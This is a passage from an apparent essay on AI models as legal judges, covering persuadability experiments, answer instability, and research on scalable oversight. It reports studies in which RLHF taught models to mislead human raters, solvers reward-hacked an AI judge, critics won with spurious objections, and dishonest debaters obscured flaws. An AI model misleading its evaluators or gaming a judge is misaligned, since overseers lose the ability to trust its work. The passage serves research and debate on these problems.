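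Ranking the models by their similarity to human judges would give a third order. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout come closest to the federal judges in overall score, at 50% against 52%, though the models and the judges may have chosen the wrong law in different cases. Few people would choose either model as a judge because of that similarity.

### Measuring accuracy without an answer key

Hard cases have no known correct answer, so consistency can easily be mistaken for accuracy. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment with 158,388 decisions by five AI systems. Each system advised someone who could break a contract for a more profitable deal and still fully compensate the other side. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether this is ethical. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9%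 of the time. GPT-5 was as consistent here as in the car-accident case, but that doesn't show its answer was correct. Posner gives a different reason for leaving close calls to people: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

Hasday distinguishes three ways to show that a robot judge is more accurate than a human one. The first is consensus, as in baseball. Human umpires get about 8% of ball and strike calls wrong, and even opponents of the radar system used in the top minor league accept that it is more accurate. But the league still had to choose what the system should measure. Under the written rule, a pitch that only clips the edge of the three-dimensional strike zone is arguably a strike. Human umpires usually call it a ball, which is what players and fans expect. The machine can apply either definition almost perfectly, so its precision doesn't settle which one is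 right. The differences between Wyoming's judges and GPT-5 were also partly about which standard to apply.

The second way is to compare performance on an agreed measure. For bail decisions, this can be whether released defendants return to court and whether they commit another crime. Hasday cites an estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues that an algorithm could reduce crime by 14.4% to 24.7% without jailing more people. *Man and machine* (2026) points out that another risk tool recommended cash bail more harshly than necessary and misclassified more defendants than judges working alone.

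Even bail records show only some of the right answers, because when a judge jails someone, nobody learns what that person would have done if released. People also disagree about how many unnecessary detentions are justified to prevent one crime. Most rulings are not predictions, so no later event will reveal, for example, whether Ms Dunn was entitled to the brooch. Hasday's measure, agreement with appeal courts, at least covers more of the law than bail records do.

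The third way is to trust the process. Hasday relies on the Condorcet jury theorem. If each judge is more likely than not to be right, and the judges err independently, a majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. A robot that reproduced the majority view of qualified judges would then be more accurate than a typical judge. *Man and machine* reports a similar result in bail cases. A model trained only to predict the judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges did, probably because it smoothed out their reactions to distracting details.

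If each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, the theorem implies that adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The first row below uses the judges' 77% score in Wyoming. The second uses 45%, an invented figure for a question that, as in South Dakota, fewer than half of the judges get right.

| Chance that one judge is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
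|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 87% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 45% | 43% | 37% | 16% |

On the second kind of question, a robot that followed the majority would be wrong more often than any single judge. Without an answer key, nobody can tell which row applies, and the judges' confidence doesn't help much if they tend to make the same mistakes.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (*Justice Quarterly*, 2026), a study of criminal sentencing, has the same difficulty. It uses the judges' average sentence as the benchmark but acknowledges that the correct sentence is unknown. Every model came closer to that average than the judges themselves did, and the paper infers that such models are "closer to any plausible ground truth".

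A model can be closer than the judges to their average sentence and still be further from the right one. Suppose three judges would give 3, 4 and 8 years, and a model gives 5.5. The judges' average is 5, so the model is off by half a year and the judges by 2 years on average. But if the right sentence is 3 years, the model is off by 2.5 years and the judges still by an average of 2. The study does show that models could reduce differences in sentencing between courtrooms, which matters to defendants whose sentence now depends on who hears the case.

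### Agreement about what is reasonable

For some legal questions, what people think is part of the answer. A shop must clean up a spill within a reasonable time, and a jury decides how long that is. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, put 25 such questions to 26 models and 500 people. About half of the people gave the amount they considered reasonable, and the others gave the ideal amount. Each model answered every question 20 times and was told to give only a number, with no reasoning.

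The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human answers but varied much less. On how much a city may charge for a permit to demonstrate in a park, at least half of the models' answers were exactly $50, while the people disagreed widely. The typical model answer also differed from the typical human answer on several questions about the power of governments and companies.

| What is a reasonable amount? | People's median | Models' median |
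|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on working for a former employer's competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

Across all 25 questions, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of men, white people, people over 45 and people with a bachelor's degree than to those of everyone else. The differences appeared in every family of models, but Patel and colleagues treat them as preliminary.

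The models' answer of 90 days may come from the statute rather than from a bias toward the government, since American immigration law generally gives the authorities 90 days to remove someone after a final order. Most of the models also gave 24 hours as reasonable notice for a landlord's visit, which California law presumes to be reasonable. These answers may be better than the public's if the question is what the law provides, but they are worse if it is what ordinary people would accept.

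People's answers therefore count as the known legal answer only when the law depends on what people think. A jury applying a standard of ordinary care is supposed to use the community's expectations, and a good survey of the right community measures those directly. A survey cannot establish the limitation period on a stolen brooch. Patel and colleagues note that the law also sometimes uses "reasonable" in a more technical sense, as when antitrust law forbids unreasonable restraints of trade, and public opinion does not settle what that means.

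A survey has an advantage over a Henry Test even where it can't establish the right answer. The 500 people gave their numbers without seeing what any model had written, so no model could win their agreement by writing well. If they had read a model's reasons before saying whether they agreed, the result would have measured persuasion.

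## AI judges who hear a stronger and a weaker advocate

A court has to hear both parties before it decides, because they have a right to be heard, whereas a survey can ask for a decision before anyone has argued. An AI judge therefore has to read texts that people or other programs wrote to persuade it. Persuadability is how far a judge's decision depends on which advocate argued a side rather than on the case itself. Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured it in hard cases in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*.

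### Fifteen split decisions and four AI advocates

Suttle, a law professor at Maynooth University, and Lillis, a computer scientist at University College Dublin, chose 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented. Five came from the US federal appeal courts, five from the Court of Appeal for England and Wales, and five from the Irish Supreme Court.

The advocates were four AI models, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each side of each case, every advocate wrote five arguments of up to 300 words from the facts alone, then five more after reading a summary of the arguments from the real case. That made 300 arguments per advocate, or 1,200 in total.

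The judges were 20 configurations of 2025 models, some of which differed only in how long the model could reason. In each trial, a judge read the facts, the legal issue and one argument for each side, each written by a different advocate, and then named the winner. Suttle and Lillis picked the case and the arguments at random and gave every judge the same trials, for a total of 24,000 decisions.

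Each advocate was equally likely to argue either side, so the strength of the cases should cancel out. An advocate would then win about half its trials before a judge who ignored the arguments. Suttle and Lillis measure how far a judge departs from this. If two advocates meet in n trials and win m₁ and m₂ of them, the judge's persuadability for that pair is

p = |m₁ − m₂| ÷ 2n

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, p is (75 − 25) ÷ 200, or 0.25. A p of 0 means the two advocates did equally well, and 0.5 means one of them won every trial. Adding 0.5 to p gives the stronger advocate's win rate.

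All 20 judges were persuadable to some extent. Across all pairs of advocates, the stronger advocate typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate met the weakest, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger won from 63% to over 90% of the time. At 90%, a party with the weaker advocate who swapped with the other side would go, on average, from a 10% chance of winning to a 90% chance on the same facts.

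The judge with that highest rate was a DeepSeek model that courts can run on their own computers. Suttle (2026) notes in *Judge Dread?* that running a model locally may be critical for keeping case papers private. The strongest advocate beat the weakest 66% to 79% of the time when the judges were the large models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The outcome also depended on the case, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly favored one party in 11 to 13 of the 15 cases, whichever advocates appeared.

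### Firm judgment or random choice

A judge can score low because it works out the answer and sticks to it, so it matters little who argues. But a judge can also score low because it can't tell a good argument from a bad one and in effect picks at random, which gives each advocate about half the wins. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest score in the experiment, and few people would expect such a small model to be the most independent judge.

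Suttle and Lillis distinguished the two explanations with one-sided trials. Each judge first decided a case from the facts alone, then read an argument by GPT-5.1 for the side it had ruled against. A judge with a firm view should usually keep it, while a judge who can't evaluate arguments is likely to accept the only one it reads. In a second version, the judge saw its earlier answer before reading the argument.

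They also reran the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. The table compares five of the judges. The win rates cover all pairs of advocates and are based on the arguments written from the facts alone.

| Judge | Stronger advocate's win rate | Winner changed when the order was reversed | Decision changed after a one-sided argument | Decision changed when the judge also saw its earlier answer |
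|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 60% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Magistral Small | 61% | 38% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 69% | 16% | 76% | 59% |

The first four judges have almost the same win rate in the main experiment, but for different reasons. GPT-5.1 usually kept its decision when given a one-sided argument against it, so it seems to have had a view of its own. GPT-5-nano usually changed its decision, and reversing the order changed its choice of winner slightly more than half the time. The order made little difference to DeepSeek-chat, but it followed the stronger advocate fairly consistently.

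Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept to its answer when it started afresh, but changed it more than half the time when it saw its own earlier answer followed by an objection. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy. Sycophancy matters less when two parties argue opposite sides and there is no single user to agree with. A court that sent its draft ruling to the losing party for comment would bring the problem back.

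Reversing the order changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on which of the 20 judges was deciding. Eight judges consistently favored the first or the second party. Suttle and Lillis conclude that order has effects beyond the models' ordinary inconsistency, but this is clearer for some judges than for others. When given no arguments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most common answer 97% of the time, so two runs would disagree in at most 6% of cases. Reversing the order changed 18% of its decisions, more than this inconsistency would explain. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its most common answer 92% of the time, so two runs would disagree in 8% to 15% of cases. Reversing the order changed 11% of its decisions, which is within that range, so the order may have had little effect.

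Speaking order also affects human debate judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), they were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

The 15 appeals have no agreed answers, so the one-sided trials can't show whether the judges changed their minds for the better. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested this on tasks that do have right answers, such as deciding whether a text is toxic or whether an AI wrote it. Nine models gave verdicts on items chosen for their difficulty, then faced objections whether or not the verdicts were right. When scripted objections changed a verdict, 56% to 63% of the changes were away from the right answer. The figure rose to 70% when another AI adapted its objections over ten rounds. A judge who was right 60% of the time and then changed verdicts at random would also make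 about 60% of its changes in the wrong direction, so these results are less bad than they look. They still suggest that giving way to objections seldom made these judges more accurate.

### Good points or good prose

An advocate can win by raising a point that the judge would have missed, or by presenting the same points more attractively. Judges should respond only to the new point, because better presentation gives them nothing more to consider about the case. Suttle and Lillis tried several ways of telling these two kinds of win apart.

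One test compared arguments written from the facts alone with arguments written after the advocate had read a summary of the real lawyers' points. If judges respond to content, the summary should help weaker advocates catch up. The gap between advocates narrowed for 14 of the 20 judges, but not by a statistically significant amount for any of them.

They then had GPT-4o argue against itself, with the summary given to only one side, and did the same with GPT-5.1. Four judges decided each contest. The side with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, with win rates between 51% and 68%, though only the 68% result was statistically significant on its own. Suttle and Lillis calculate that eight wins out of eight would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence if the four judges read the same arguments, because the eight results would then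 not be independent. But the summary helped GPT-4o more than GPT-5.1, as we would expect if the weaker advocate had been missing good points.

Another test compared how much the choice of advocate mattered in three countries. Models probably know American law best and Irish law least, so if they recognize good legal points, the choice should matter more in the American cases than in the Irish ones. It did in 34 of 40 comparisons between those two countries. But the differences among all three countries were significant in only 13 of 40, and five cases per country is too few to rule out that a good advocate had more to argue in the American cases.

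Suttle and Lillis also found that arguments relying mainly on the wording of the law won more often than those relying mainly on its purpose. GPT-5.1 relied mainly on purpose in 36% of its arguments, compared with 55% to 66% for the other advocates. This may partly explain its success, but advocates may also turn to purpose when the wording is against them. The number of points an advocate made had no consistent effect. The Qwen models favored advocates who made more points, while Gemini 3 Pro favored those who made fewer.

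Content therefore played some part in persuading these judges, but the experiments don't show how large a part. The summaries had a small effect, so style could account for much of the persuasion.

### Two law graduates and 180 pairs of arguments

Suttle and Lillis also asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of arguments. Both arguments in a pair supported the same side of the same case, and the graduates said which one was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, while two people choosing at random would have agreed on about 90. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.116.

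Like the AI judges, both graduates chose GPT-5.1's arguments most often. The AI judges found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate put it last. The first graduate put Gemini 3 Pro clearly last, while the second rated it about level with Claude and GPT-4o. These differences are a further reason to doubt Volokh's suggestion that a program can predict which opinions lawyers will find persuasive.

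The low agreement also matters for any panel that certifies an AI by its persuasiveness. One possibility is that each pair contained a more persuasive argument and each graduate, judging independently, picked it two times in three. They would then have agreed in

(2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9

of pairs, which is exactly 100 of 180. If so, one reader's vote is weak evidence of persuasiveness, but more readers help. A majority of three such readers would pick the more persuasive argument 74% of the time, and a majority of eleven would do so 88% of the time.

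Votes this noisy also pull every contestant's score toward 50%, which is close to the pass mark for a program that only has to match the average human. Suppose a program's opinions are less persuasive than a human's in 60% of comparisons, and the panel casts 100 votes, each on a different pair. If readers always recognized the more persuasive opinion, the program would have about a 3% chance of winning at least half the votes. If they recognized it two times in three, the chance would be more than 25%.

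The other possibility is that the graduates had different tastes, which would also explain why they disagreed about Gemini. Adding readers would then give a better average of lawyers' tastes, but the result would depend on whom the organizers invited. Two graduates are too few to show which explanation is right. Organizers could find out by giving each reader some of the same pairs again a few weeks later. Readers have different tastes if they mostly repeat their own choices but disagree with each other, and are guessing if they contradict themselves.

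The task was hard, and the two graduates had less experience than a panel of retired judges would. The contract-law professors agreed more often, but they compared AI answers with hurried human ones, which probably differed more in quality. Comparing a good AI judge with good human judges would be closer to the graduates' task, since the opinions would be of similar quality.

### The same question asked twenty times

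An AI judge can also reach different decisions on the same arguments. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 federal appeals that the judges had decided by two votes to one. They used o1 to summarize the facts and each side's best arguments, with the names changed so that models would be less likely to recognize the cases. They then asked three models each question 20 times in identical words.

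Blair-Stanek and Van Durme set the models' temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word fragment, and at zero the software should always take the most probable one. Even so, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave both possible answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 50.4%. A question counted if even one of its 20 answers differed, so many of these questions were far from an even split. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that computers may add numbers in a different order from run to run, which produces tiny rounding differences. These can change which of two almost equally probable fragments the model chooses, and everything written afterward builds on that choice.

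A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and found none of the analysis unsound. The model had weighed the arguments differently in the two answers. In one case about commercial speech, the outcome depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the model answered that question differently across runs.

Both answers might therefore pass a check of their reasoning, and the losing party would not learn from either one that another run could have gone the other way. If a model favors one side in 14 runs out of 20, two litigants with identical cases have a 42% chance of getting different results (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare this to Judge James Shull, whom the Virginia Supreme Court removed from office after he settled a child custody question by tossing a coin. The comparison is a little harsh, because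 the model at least gives relevant reasons, but the losing party would have a similar complaint.

The models are old, but newer ones have the same problem to some degree. When they heard no arguments, the judges in Suttle and Lillis's experiment gave their most common answer in 71% to 97% of runs. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the same 50 pairs of chatbot answers ten times each, and its verdict varied on 20% of the pairs. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model extracted the legal issues from the same judgments twice, and the two lists had an overlap score of only 78.3%.

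A court could run the program many times and publish the split. A 14 to 6 result would show the parties how close the case was, which a single confident opinion conceals. Deciding by majority would also make the outcome more repeatable, but it would not make the outcome correct. On these questions, the three models agreed with the real court's decision only 46% to 54% of the time.

### How persuadable a judge should be

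A judge's persuadability should not be zero. The right to a hearing means little if nothing a party says can change the result, and judges are more likely to get the answer right when they hear both sides. But Suttle and Lillis also expect judges to decide for themselves rather than award the case to whoever argued it better. They quote the philosopher Amalia Amaya, who wants judges to avoid both "floppiness" and "rigidity". They don't claim to know the correct score, which they consider partly a political question about how a justice system should treat people who argue less well.

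The parties in these trials had the same facts and the same law whichever advocate they were assigned. If a judge rules for a tenant because the tenant's advocate found a good point, the next tenant with a weaker advocate loses on identical facts. This is a problem even in a hard case, where both results are defensible and following the better argument may seem reasonable. Suttle worries that deciding this way favors people who can pay for the best advocate, human or AI. Cheap AI advocates might narrow the gap between rich and poor litigants, but only if both sides use equally good ones. The strongest and weakest advocates in the trials were two OpenAI models released about a year and a half apart.

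Nobody could detect this problem from a single opinion, as with the loan decisions that changed with the applicant's religion. To measure it, a court would have to swap the advocates and run the case again.

Suttle told Legal Futures, in *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*, that people should not regard legal AI models as "objective analysts of law or facts". His results support that, but lawyers' arguments also influence human judges. Suttle says nobody knows how much, so it is unclear whether AI judges are worse.

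Existing studies of human judges have mixed results. *The Influence of Oral Arguments on the U.S. Supreme Court* (Johnson, Wahlbeck and Spriggs, 2006) used the grades Justice Harry Blackmun privately gave lawyers who appeared before him, and found that the justices tended to vote for the side whose lawyer he had graded higher. But Blackmun may have given better grades to lawyers with better cases, and unlike Suttle and Lillis, the researchers couldn't assign lawyers to sides at random.

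*Lawyer rankings either do not matter for litigation outcomes or are redundant* (Hanretty, 2016) found no significant benefit from higher-ranked barristers in English and Welsh tax cases between 1996 and 2010. Better barristers might still help, since they may take on much harder cases or the rankings may be a poor measure of skill. Stanford Law School's *When Reputation Isn’t Enough* (2025) reports that American law firms' size, revenue and reputation are poor predictors of their results in court.

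Research on juries offers a rougher comparison. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without a statement by the defendant. For most models, the statement left about 70% to 80% of decisions unchanged. Wu compares this with an experiment in which 66% to 75% of human jurors kept to their first impression. But the people and the models faced different cases, and a defendant's statement to a jury is not much like two legal arguments before a judge.

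A direct comparison would give human judges Suttle and Lillis's cases and arguments, with the advocates assigned at random. Federal judges have already spent about an hour each on experiments of this kind. Each judge could decide only a few cases and would remember a case if asked to decide it again, so the study would need many judges to detect a difference of ten percentage points.

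## AI trained to win human approval, and debate as a remedy

Suttle and Lillis used their advocate models as the developers had released them. Developers usually finish training such models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes a model more likely to give answers that people rate highly. People sometimes approve wrong answers, so a model can get better at winning approval without getting better at the task.

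### How training on ratings works

People first rate a model's answers, or choose the better of two. Having people rate every answer that training requires would be too expensive, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. The main model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

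Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three measures of the same answer. R* is whether it is correct, R(human) is a person's rating, and R(train) is the reward model's score. Developers want a high R*, but training can only optimize R(train). If raters overlook some type of error, the reward model learns to overlook it too, so training does not penalize the main model for making it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it.

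A reward model is close to Volokh's "likely persuasion meter", but his program would use the meter only to choose among finished drafts. RLHF changes the language model itself, so even its first draft tends to be one that raters would approve. This can go wrong even if nobody intends to mislead anyone.

### Approval rises and correctness does not

Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience in reading and question-answering, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten computing or electronics students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. Raters earned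 more for correct decisions and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on people's judgments of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. They had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, a check similar to the one raters had used in a pilot study.

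| Task and source of the reward | Change in raters' approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Even if raters had accepted every correct answer, the ratio that made acceptance informative in the example of 1,000 opinions would have fallen from about 2.4 to 1.5 in the top row and from about 3.4 to 2.1 in the bottom row. With the first reward model, raters' decisions on the reading task were wrong 58.5% of the time after RLHF, which is worse than random guessing.

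The raters had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The reward therefore caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. The method they used had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on these programs.

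The models were small and are now old. A court also has more than three minutes to read an opinion, and more time would presumably have helped the raters. But the law professors in the contract-law contest spent about 45 seconds on each pair of answers, so the time limit is not unrealistic for a contest that needs thousands of votes.

### Persuasion and accuracy in conversation

A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 models and measured how far their opinions moved toward the position the model argued for. An AI system with web search then checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and rated 81% of them as accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

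One part of the study tested a method similar to Volokh's selection rule. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how far each reply would move a person's opinion. Open-source models then wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and the software sent the one with the highest score. The models became 2.3 percentage points more persuasive, and the share of their claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 points. That drop is small, so choosing among a dozen drafts need not greatly reduce accuracy.

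Other changes came with larger drops in accuracy. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI has not published how it trained the two versions, so the comparison doesn't show that training for persuasion caused the errors. The evidence on instructions is clearer because the researchers randomly assigned which of eight persuasion strategies a model was told to use. Telling it to use facts and evidence persuaded people most. With that instruction, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% of them were accurate. With the other strategies, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate.

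The models were more persuasive when they made more claims, but they also got more of those claims wrong. In the most persuasive conditions, they made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% (six or seven) were inaccurate. The average across all conditions was 5.6 claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people, because when the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

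Persuasiveness and accuracy do not always move in opposite directions. Training open-source models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations made them 4.9 points more accurate, with no clear effect on persuasion. The participants were members of the public talking about politics, and a written message persuaded them less than a conversation did. Lawyers reading an opinion may well be harder to persuade. But they too tend to trust a text that cites a lot of authority, and checking many citations takes much longer than checking a few.

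### Why an opponent might help

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, and each is rewarded only for winning. The researchers hoped that a false answer would be harder to defend than to attack, because the opponent can search the whole argument for its weakest point and the judge then has to settle only that point. In the brooch case, the opponent would quote the words in *Armory v Delamirie* about the rightful owner, and the judge would need to read only one sentence of a law report.

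Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. Debaters who had access to the story argued in front of a judge who did not, for three rounds with up to 150 words per argument. In the comparison condition, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was correct half the time, while the judge's side questioned the adviser.

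| What the judge had to go on | AI judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also had the models write several versions of each argument and keep the one that another model predicted would be most persuasive. This made the AI judge more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. Debaters won more often when arguing for the correct answer, and selection increased that advantage, but it helped a single adviser more when the adviser was wrong. In these experiments, selecting for persuasiveness therefore did harm only when there was no opponent to respond to the argument.

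In the debates, software also marked every quotation that really appeared in the story, and judges were told to trust only those. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without this check, a debater could make up a different story in which its own answer was right. Their result supports relying on persuasion when the debater faces an opponent and its quotations are verified, and a panel in a Henry Test has much less help than this.

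### When the judge can read the sources

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, and debate beat a single adviser on all of them. On six sets, the judge had the same information as the debaters, much as a court can read the statute and the precedents for itself, and debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. On the other three, where only the debaters could see an article, judges did better with a debate than without one, and better still when they could read the article themselves.

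In another version, the adviser chose which answer to defend, much as an AI judge chooses a result and then writes the opinion. It chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. The weaker AI judges were about equally convinced whether it had chosen correctly or incorrectly, so their agreement was almost no evidence that the answer was right. When the adviser faced an opponent, the judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also somewhat more of the right ones.

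In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. A strong model proposed solutions to programming or logic problems, and a second copy of that model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with each solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models, compared with hearing only from the solver. In those three, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions they rejected stayed about the same.

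In all three pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had a critic, summarizing the criticism as if it were testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits the expectation that judges in court read the cases lawyers cite. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so one good criticism that the judge checks may be as useful as a long exchange.

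### Judges who already have an opinion

In two more recent studies, participants already had beliefs about the topic. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people who held mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were skeptical of them. Each judged several factual claims, first alone and then after hearing either a debate or a single adviser. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

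The single adviser's average result understates the harm done by advisers who argued for the wrong answer. In 140 sessions, such an adviser was paired with a person who had started with the right answer, and about half of these people changed their minds. Debate reduced this mistake among people with mainstream views, who switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of adviser sessions. Skeptics also did better with debate than with a single adviser, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

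In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on ten little-known scientific and technical topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They chose the judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Even with debate, accuracy was not far above the 50% that guessing would give.

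AI judges started from a much higher level and gained less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85.3% to 78.9%, a fall that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had panels of judges deliberate. When the AI judges on a panel were similar, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one. The pattern reversed on more diverse panels. If human panels behave the same way, retired judges who discuss an opinion before voting could talk a colleague out of a correct objection, especially if they all have the same background.

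Professional training probably doesn't solve this. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* notes that even trained judges are prone to hindsight bias and to errors in statistical reasoning.

### Training a model against an opponent

Irving proposed using debate in training, so that the prospect of a capable critic would discourage a model from giving wrong answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using mathematics problems and a weaker AI judge in place of human raters. One copy of a model solved a problem, another criticized the solution, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was the remaining share. If six of the eight votes favored the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

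Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising, but its accuracy improved early and then fell. Wen and colleagues had found the same problem with human raters and an older, less capable model. The judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones held roughly steady for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

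The peak itself was only slightly higher. It was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded answers for matching the answer key. Debate therefore closed

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. Staying near the peak matters more in practice, because developers who have no answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so don't know when to stop.

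Debate worked only with restrictions on the critic. In early trials without a word limit, critics wrote at length and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Limiting them to 150 words or fewer fixed this but prevented them from explaining subtle errors properly. The researchers think that without some such restriction, debate training probably leads to exploiting the judge by default. In a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic still learned to win with spurious objections.

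The judge in the Google DeepMind experiment also had instructions to consider only the final answer, so a solver who reached the right number by bad reasoning was supposed to win. Under that rule the brooch opinion would earn full marks, because Ms Dunn does keep the brooch. A court that trained a program this way would reward correct results, and would still have to check whether the reasons were good.

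### Flaws that nobody can find

A critic can help only if it can find the flaw in an argument. In one form of debate, a debater breaks a hard claim into smaller ones, the opponent picks one to challenge, and they repeat this until the remaining question is simple enough for the judge. A dishonest debater can exploit this by choosing a breakdown so intricate that the opponent can't find the mistake, despite being sure there is one. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. It appeared in experiments in 2020, before anyone had a theoretical answer to it.

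Suppose an argument has 100 steps, its conclusion depends on all of them, and exactly one is false. If neither debater can tell which, an honest opponent who picks a step at random has a 1% chance of picking the false one. The other 99% of the time, the judge sees a true step and the false conclusion wins.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes what the opponent has to do. The prover still breaks the claim into smaller ones, but the opponent, now called the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a claim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the example, one step in 100 is false, so the estimator can fairly give every step 99%. The prover can't find a step where that estimate is far off, so the estimator wins without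 finding the flaw.

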